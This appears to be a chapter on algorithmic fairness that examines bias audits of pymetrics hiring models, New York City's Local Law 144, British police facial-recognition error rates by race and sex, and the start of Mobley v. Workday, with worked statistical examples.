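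A Seldonian algorithm can give its guarantee even for Than's population, because testing a model is easier than learning one. The safety test requires only an estimate of the model's average error in each group, not the outcome for every type of person. About 4,100 people per group are enough to measure the gap to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many types there are. If the model made no mistakes in the easy group and was wrong 25% of the time elsewhere, the test would detect the gap, and the algorithm would almost certainly return "No Solution Found".

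## The pymetrics hiring tests and what a bias audit can miss

A company that sells hiring software may build a separate model for every job its clients advertise, so a promise of fairness has to cover hundreds of models and as many pools of applicants. The startup pymetrics, which scored applicants by how they played online games, said that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule. Outside computer scientists checked the company's process in 2020 and found that it worked as described. A later study of 4.2 million applications still found dozens of jobs for which pymetrics models had recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than other groups.

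### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games, most of them based on psychological experiments. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability, and nobody could win or lose them. The software recorded each person's play as a list of numbers. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company used these numbers to build a model for each client:

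1. An analyst from pymetrics asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured performance.
2. Employees who already did the job played the games, and pymetrics kept the results of the high performers, usually 50 to 100 people.
3. The company drew a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble the people likely to apply.
4. A learning algorithm looked for the boundary that best separated the high performers from the comparison group.
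5. New applicants played the games, and the model scored them by how closely they resembled the high performers.

The label was therefore whether someone belonged to the employer's successful staff, not whether they succeeded in the job. If most of those employees were men, and men tended to play some games differently, the model could learn to score men's style of play more highly, much as Amazon's model gave more weight to verbs from men's résumés.

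### How pymetrics applied the four-fifths rule

To prevent this, pymetrics tested each model on what it called a bias group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race. It represented every racial group and both sexes equally. The company then searched for a combination of game results that predicted well and produced small gaps between groups.

Suppose a model that uses every game passes 50% of the most successful group and 36% of the least successful. The impact ratio is 0.72, so the model fails. Removing one of the reaction-time measures changes the pass rates to 48% and 41%, raising the ratio to 0.85. This version may be slightly worse at identifying good employees, but pymetrics could release it. If no version was both fair and accurate enough, the analyst could ask the employer to reconsider which staff to use as examples. Otherwise, pymetrics abandoned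 the model.

The finished models did not use race or sex, and all applicants for a job faced the same cut-off. At least on its face, the method therefore complied with the 1991 ban on group-specific cut-offs.

Clients usually saw three tiers, with the lower half of scores marked "not recommended" and the top 30% "highly recommended". The company checked the impact ratio at both boundaries, because the same scores can pass the rule at one cut-off and fail it at another. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves, and B's average is 0.15 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that passes 50% of A passes 44% of B, a ratio of 0.88, and one that passes 30% of A passes 25% of B, a ratio of 0.83. But if an employer raises the cut-off until only 10% of A passes, 7.6% of B passes, and the ratio falls to 0.76. An employer with thousands of applicants might well set the cut-off that high.

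### The outside audit

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. The company funded the work through a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings so that payment could not depend on the result. It also provided the computing power. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors posted the contract and budget on Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* web page.

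The auditors read the source code that pymetrics had used for seven clients and had the full data for one of them. They asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial groups |
| Do the models use race or sex? | No, nor obvious proxies such as zip codes |
| Can a client get a biased model released by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and could not |
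| Can a careless or dishonest employee release an untested model? | The software allows it, but the company requires a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer |
| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test? | Not enough to change the result |

The last question concerned people who skipped a game. The company filled in each missing result with the median for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that some groups had more missing results than others and that groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent some of them. When the researchers filled in the missing results in the test data by several other methods, the model still passed the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

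The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit was limited in scope. The two sides had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. The auditors also didn't investigate whether the games predicted job performance. They left out the company's yearly checks on how its models treated real applicants, so the audit covered only what happened before release.

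Wilson and colleagues identified the main weakness of testing a model before release. The bias group consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race, and future applicants for a particular job might differ from them. A model that passed the test could then fail in use, like the rule in the earlier example that selected everyone with a certain certificate. The yearly checks were supposed to catch such models, which pymetrics would then replace.

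### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined how the models affected real applicants. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022, submitted by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not block the findings.

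A score of at least 0.5 counted as a recommendation, as the company advised. By this measure, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the pooled results passed the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

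But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race, comparing each racial group with the group that had the highest selection rate. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. If the two groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants and selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined, the test calculates

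z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model selects 300 of 500 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The ratio is 0.75, *p* is 57.5% and *z* is 2.8, so the position shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 100 white and 20 Black applicants, *z* would be 1.2, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The last two columns in this table count positions with adverse impact before and after a correction for the large number of tests.

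| Group | Positions tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures are 14.7% and 18.5%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have advanced.

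After correction, about 17% of computing and mathematics positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Differences by sex alone were rare, with 17 positions disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men. However, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a group that the 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine.

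These results do not contradict the audit. Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics tested its models on past players, while Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes among actual applicants. Differences between those groups are a plausible cause of the failures, though the study did not test this. The 0.5 cut-off may also have differed from those pymetrics used when it checked some models.

### How pooling jobs hides disparities

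Opposite disparities in different jobs can cancel out in a pooled audit, as the subgroup disparities did in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a vendor's models screen 200 applicants for each of two jobs.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
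| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both models fail the four-fifths rule badly, but their combined figures are equal for the two groups. An applicant from group B who wants warehouse work is not helped by the other model's higher selection rate for B.

In the pymetrics data, the disparities did not fully cancel out. Far more positions disadvantaged Black applicants than white applicants, but the overall ratio still passed because most positions passed. Failing models could screen a quarter of Black applicants' applications without pulling the overall ratio below 0.8.

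Pooling can also make fair models look biased. Suppose the model for one job selects 80% of applicants from both group A and group B, and the model for another job selects 20% from both. If 150 members of A apply for the first job and 50 for the second, while 50 members of B apply for the first and 150 for the second, the pooled selection rates will be 65% for A and 35% for B. The ratio is 0.54, although each model treated the groups identically. The vendor would be blamed for differences in where people applied.

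### Breaches that chance produces

When each job is tested separately, even a perfectly fair tool, like the lottery described earlier, will fail some of the tests by chance. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for every job. In about 3% of jobs, group B will by chance do enough worse than group A that the difference is significant and the ratio is below 0.8. A vendor with 1,000 such jobs should expect about 30 to fail this way against group B, and about 30 against group A.

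The risk is higher when there are several groups and auditors compare each with the most successful, because that group is often the luckiest. With four groups of equal size, a fair tool would produce a significant shortfall for any given group in about 6% of jobs, or roughly 46 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found 136, so chance may explain some of the breaches but not most.

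Their correction for the number of tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, removes the weakest evidence. Each position has a *p*-value, the probability that a fair tool would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With ten positions, the procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.050. It finds the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit, then counts that position and all those ranked before it. Suppose the six smallest values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.040 and 0.045, and the other four are above 0.05. All six would be significant in a single test, but only the first four count here, because the fifth and sixth limits are 0.025 and 0.030. The procedure aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions counted are false alarms, which would be about four of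 the 82 for Black applicants.

Someone judging the vendor should use the correction, which allows for the hundreds of other jobs. But a worker suing over one job, or an agency investigating one employer, has reason to look at that job alone. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcing the law.

A vendor would find it hard to use the kind of high-probability bound that Seldonian algorithms use to rule out breaches in every job. In the earlier example, certifying a gap of at most 5 percentage points took about 4,100 people per group. But the pymetrics data included about 155,000 applications from people who identified themselves as Black, an average of fewer than 90 per position.

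### Missing data on race and job performance

About 60% of the applicants in the study had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count of affected people too low, because those applicants include members of affected groups and some positions had too few responses to test. That is likely, but the effect on the rates is harder to predict, because applicants who state their race may play the games differently from those who do not. The company had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could prevent pymetrics from asking, which may explain why the study had race data for a much smaller share of applicants.

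The data end in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics, so they may not describe its current models. Many of the jobs were also in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. More applicants came from London than from any other city.

The researchers also did not know how well any applicant would have done the job, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify a low impact ratio in court, or whether pymetrics had an equally good model with a smaller disparity. They did not observe whom the employers finally hired either, although an applicant marked "not recommended" had little chance of passing the first stage, because the average position drew 2,404 applications.

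### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

An applicant whom one employer rejects has less chance of a different result at the next if both use the same vendor. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other job that used its tests, so one poor session could affect every such application in that period. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, which would give the same person the same score at each.

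Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were rejected for all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, far more than independent decisions would produce. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people.

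To see how applicants might have done elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 models. The least successful person passed 52 of them. The researchers then assumed that people would apply only for jobs connected to their own through shared applicants. Under that assumption, a person would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

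For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The researchers treated résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant. The results were close to what they would be if employers decided independently. Among applicants with two applications, for example, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Among those with 16, 1.5% heard from nobody, compared with a predicted 1.2%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the additional repeated rejections at pymetrics may be a feature of screening by a single vendor.

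The comparison is weaker than those figures suggest, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judge them separately will often reject the same people for good reason. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the rest. Each employer then rejects 50% overall. If their decisions were unrelated, 25% of people who applied to two employers would be rejected by both. In this example the figure would be 34%, even if the employers used different software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They have shown that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how much of this came from employers sharing a vendor.

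Some philosophers also doubt that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one vacancy each. If both firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant and the second hires the runner-up. Different rankings may change who is left out, but one person is still jobless.

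This is a good reply to the fear that shared software will raise unemployment, but it does not remove the concern about who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm ranked some group last, using a single algorithm everywhere would guarantee that group's exclusion, whereas a mixture of algorithms might let some of its members through. They also describe the opposite case, in which no algorithm is that biased but several different ones happen to exclude all of a group between them. Investigators can also detect bias more easily in a shared system. In the pymetrics study, for example, one vendor's records covered 156 employers.

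### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* forbids an employer to use such a tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcement in July 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions*, and each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

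For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. These calculations do not cover age or disability, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

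Local Law 144 sets no passing score for a bias audit, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law. The published figure might help a rejected applicant start a discrimination claim, even though the federal government disputes the legal basis of the four-fifths rule.

The law's rules also allow the kind of pooling that concealed the disparities at pymetrics. A vendor may give an auditor records from many employers, and an employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge all the data, without separating jobs or even employers. Pymetrics could have used that method and published its ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for each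 position, although small employers would then have too few people in many groups for a reliable test.

### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet that definition: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

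Suppose a recruiter receives 2,000 applications, sorts them by score and reads the first 100, paying equal attention to experience and education. The score alone determines which 1,900 applications nobody reads. The employer may still decide that the score does not outweigh other factors and that no audit is necessary.

Outsiders cannot easily check such decisions. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students look for the required disclosures from 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from only 18. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or concluded that their tool was exempt. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The researchers found that the disclosures had limited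 benefit for job seekers, partly because they were hard to find and use.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints, but applicants have little basis for making one if they don't know how a tool scored them or others.

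The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data used and public posting. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, Timko and Schmidt report, but declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to study why complaints were so rare. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

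*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warns employers that limited enforcement does not mean low risk. By November 2026, the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

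A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's, Cunningham and Witt explain, but requires employers to notify applicants about automated tools rather than audit them. Courts may still consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone brings a discrimination claim.

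## Police facial recognition in Britain and unequal error rates

British police use facial recognition to find wanted people in crowds and to identify suspects in photographs. The software estimates whether two pictures show the same person. That question has a definite answer when police make the decision, unlike the question of who will reoffend or succeed in a job. Testers can measure each group's error rate using photographs of known people, and developers can shrink the gaps between groups by making the software more accurate. But police can still choose a setting that produces large gaps, or scan some groups far more than others.

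### How the software compares faces

Police use facial recognition in three ways. In retrospective searches, officers compare a picture from a security camera or phone with a database of custody photographs. In live recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. In operator-initiated searches, an officer photographs someone with a phone and checks the picture immediately. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live recognition in March 2026.

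Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, measures its features and turns them into a list of numbers. It compares this list with the lists for stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a possible match, and an officer compares the pictures before deciding what to do.

Suppose a wanted man scores 0.75 against his own custody photograph because the light is poor, and a stranger who resembles him scores 0.65. At a threshold of 0.7, the software flags only the wanted man. At 0.6 it flags both men, and at 0.8 it flags neither. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Scores from different products are not comparable, so 0.8 may be strict for one and lenient for another.

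Perfect prediction would remove the conflict between fairness criteria. Face matching can come much closer to it than risk scores like COMPAS can, because two people seldom have identical faces. The volunteers in the British tests described below included a pair of identical twins, and neither of the two systems mistook one for the other.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its trial of live facial recognition. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force used NEC's NeoFace Watch software about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges was not on a watchlist but said he had been near the cameras twice.

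One of those occasions was in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, when the force used three watchlists with 919 entries in total. The software reported ten possible matches, eight correct and two wrong. Police did not intervene in one of the wrong cases. The day's matches led to two arrests.

The public sector equality duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions could affect protected groups. A lower court had found no breach, because nothing suggested when the force began trialling the software that it might discriminate. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed, holding that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

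The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the software for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. They also held that the project's status as a trial was no excuse, and said that gathering the information was, if anything, more important at that stage.

Bridges also won on two other grounds. The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists, and its data protection assessment was deficient. But the court found that the benefits of using the cameras outweighed the minor effect on Bridges's privacy, and it issued a declaration instead of ordering the force to stop.

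The Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence the software was biased, but the force breached the equality duty by failing to investigate whether it was. The judgment sets no limit on the difference in error rates a force may accept once it has investigated, although separate rules against indirect discrimination still apply.

An expert witness, Dr Jain, had told the court that a proper evaluation would need to examine the faces used to train the software. Those faces could help explain a bias, but testers can measure the bias without them by running the finished software on faces whose identities they know. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

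### The 2023 test of live recognition

Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later ran video of the deployments through version 4 of NeoFace, comparing the volunteers with 178,000 custody photographs, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. None of the photographs showed the volunteers, so any match was false. The laboratory then added the volunteers' photographs to measure how often the software recognized them.

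At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognized volunteers on 89% of their walks past the cameras and produced a false match on 0.3%. Real watchlists are much smaller than the one tested. Mansfield assumed that false matches fall in proportion to the number of photographs, which gives one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000 and one per 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. An earlier version recognized only 72% of people and raised a false alert for one in 1,000, even with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. NEC had therefore reduced both missed matches and false alerts, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

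The racial differences depended on the threshold. At 0.56, 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white volunteers had at least one false match, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks and white volunteers made 45%. At 0.6, seven volunteers had at least one false match, and Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.64 there were no false matches. Mansfield therefore called the system equitable at 0.6 or above and advised police to stay in that range where possible.

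That conclusion rests on very few errors. None of the seven people was white, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if everyone faced the same risk. This calculation exaggerates the evidence of bias because the pattern was chosen after the result was known. Still, seven people are too few to establish that the rates are equal.

The software also recognized Black women on 83% of their walks, compared with 90% for everyone else, a difference just short of statistical significance. A missed match can help someone avoid arrest, but it could harm the missing and vulnerable people whom police also put on watchlists.

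### The 2025 test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory reused photographs of the earlier volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. Of the 401 volunteers, 111 were Black, 98 Asian and 168 white.

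When a volunteer's own photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's photograph in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The table shows the percentage of true matches found in the first set of searches and the percentage of searches in the second set that returned at least one false match.

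| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, 3.8% of searches for women produced false matches, compared with 1.5% for men. Most of that gap came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Reporting the results by race alone would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men.

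Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduced the gap between Black and white people's false match rates from 39 percentage points to about 5, but increased the ratio between them from about 4 to more than 100. The second ratio is very imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% had an equally large standard error. A regulator that limited the difference would prefer the higher threshold, while one that limited the ratio might prefer the lower one, even though it produces more false matches for everyone.

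At a threshold of 0.90, false matches disappeared, but the inequality shifted to missed matches. The software found the correct photograph for 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

A false match in this kind of search mainly harms someone whose photograph is in the database, because police may treat that person as a suspect. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so a false match in a search for a Black woman is usually another Black woman.

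The real database is also much larger, with more than 19 million custody photographs. If false matches increased in proportion to its size, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. The test pictures were generally clear, while police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera.

### How police and the government responded

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A laboratory's approval is therefore of limited use unless it specifies the match threshold as well as the product.

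The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had not known about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners described "a concerning in-built bias" in the database tool.

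The official summary of the test, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, reports that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public. The government also asked the police inspectorate to check whether they did.

The inspectorate's findings in November 2026 were less reassuring. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, said that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few other inquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

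Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### From a small difference to wrongful stops

A small difference in false alert rates can affect many people over a year. South Wales Police scanned about 10,000 faces per deployment during its trial, so 500 such deployments would scan 5 million. Suppose the false alert rate is 0.015% for white people and 0.030% for Black people, and that officers reject half of the false alerts after comparing the pictures.

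| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False alerts | 600 | 300 |
| Wrongful stops | 300 | 150 |

If the false alert rates were equal at 0.015%, police would wrongly stop 75 Black people a year instead of 150. The 75 additional stops result from a difference of 15 false alerts per 100,000 scans.

A test could easily miss this difference. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would need about 157,000 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Errors are more common with a watchlist of 178,000 photographs, the size Mansfield used, so a test would need about 8,800 people from each group. The volunteers included only 111 Black people.

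The rate of one false alert per 6,000 passers-by is also easy to misread as the share of alerts that are wrong. That share depends on how many passers-by are on the watchlist. If one in 5,000 were on it, then among a million people the software would recognize 178 of the 200 on the list and raise about 167 false alerts, so 48% of its alerts would be wrong. In a group where only one person in 10,000 was on the list, 65% of alerts would be wrong, even with the same error rates. This is the same conflict over base rates, but better software reduces it. With one false alert per 60,000 people, 9% of alerts would be wrong in the first group and 16% in the second.

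### Equal error rates and unequal exposure

Even software with equal error rates can burden one group more if police scan its members more often. Suppose a city has 900,000 residents in group A and 100,000 in group B, and the software raises one false alert per 6,000 scans in both groups. Police put most of their cameras where group B lives, so its members pass a camera ten times a year on average, compared with twice for members of A. The software would raise about 300 false alerts a year for A and 167 for B. That is one for every 3,000 residents in A and one for every 600 in B, a difference that an audit of error rates would not detect.

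Phone searches in South Wales are an example of unequal exposure. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. In the 2023 laboratory test, NeoFace ranked the right person first in every phone search, whatever their race or sex, so better matching would not correct this imbalance.

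The number of scans is small, and most involved people whom officers suspected of a crime, of being unlawfully at large or of breaking bail. The figures alone do not show whether officers had good reasons. The comparison with arrests may understate the disparity, since arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

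The choice of photographs on a watchlist can also make error rates unequal. Suppose every false match is between members of the same group, and every comparison within a group carries the same risk. If a watchlist has 7,500 photographs from group B and 2,500 from group A, passers-by from B will have three times the false alert rate of those from A. A test with equal numbers from each group, like the laboratory's, would not detect this.

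The National Physical Laboratory calculated how false matches depend on whom police search for, using a threshold of 0.7 and considering the highest-ranked false match in each search. With equal numbers of searches for each combination of race and sex, 37% of these false matches were Black women and 4% were white men. When it weighted the searches to match national arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. It concluded that the choice of search pictures could matter more than bias in the algorithm. But the algorithm's bias was still visible in the weighted results, where Black people made up about 10% of the arrests and 25% of the false matches.

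### The cases for and against police use

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) supports the technology largely by citing arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The arrests are direct evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence for the technology because the comparison does not separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes during the year.

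Retrospective searches can also give detectives a lead when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. Biometric Update reported that the inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" such searches and to run one before closing an investigation. Police ran more than 250,000 of these searches in 2024.

Supporters add that an officer always makes the final decision. This is a safeguard if officers spot the software's mistakes, but a match may also make them more confident in a wrong identification. The laboratory tested the software without officers, so its results do not show which effect is larger. They also do not show whether the software makes more mistakes than witnesses or officers trying to recognize suspects themselves.

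Big Brother Watch (2023) called live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance" and objected that protection against bias depended on the settings police chose. The later dispute over the national database supports the objection about settings. MCTD, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the improvement in accuracy found by the 2023 test but said fairness, transparency and accountability still needed work.

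Greater accuracy answers only some of these objections. It reduces the number of people police stop by mistake, but the cameras must still scan everyone who passes. Better results may also encourage police to use more cameras. In a joint letter reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026), digital rights groups asked for legal limits on police use and safeguards for the people affected.

### New software and a proposed law

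The Home Office has bought a replacement for the biased search algorithm. In December 2025 it said the new one had "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye. By November 2026 it was describing the algorithm as "without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for the Home Office's new matching service, using the same set of volunteers.

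The later description is stronger than a test of that size can support. Even if none of the 111 Black volunteers had a false match, up to 2.7% (at 95% confidence) of Black people in general could still be prone to one under the same conditions. The result would also apply only to the threshold, database size and picture quality used in the test.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced on 4 November that the government intended to give police use of facial recognition a specific legal basis. The government plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. These proposals are not yet law, and the announcement did not set a maximum difference in error rates.

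Under the plans, police could use facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. This would limit indiscriminate scanning, but it could also concentrate cameras in neighborhoods that already have the most police records.

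## Mobley v. Workday and what the law requires

Anti-discrimination law usually lets people sue after a system has harmed them, rather than approving the system in advance. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent the harm. The best-known American test of this approach for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against Workday, a California company whose programs help employers sort job applications. No court has decided whether those programs discriminate. The rulings so far concern whom applicants can sue, under which laws, and whether thousands of them can sue together.

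### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the lawsuit in February 2023. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the federal district court for Northern California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it had not adequately explained why a software company should be held responsible for employers' decisions, or which practice caused a disparity. The court let Mobley file a revised complaint.

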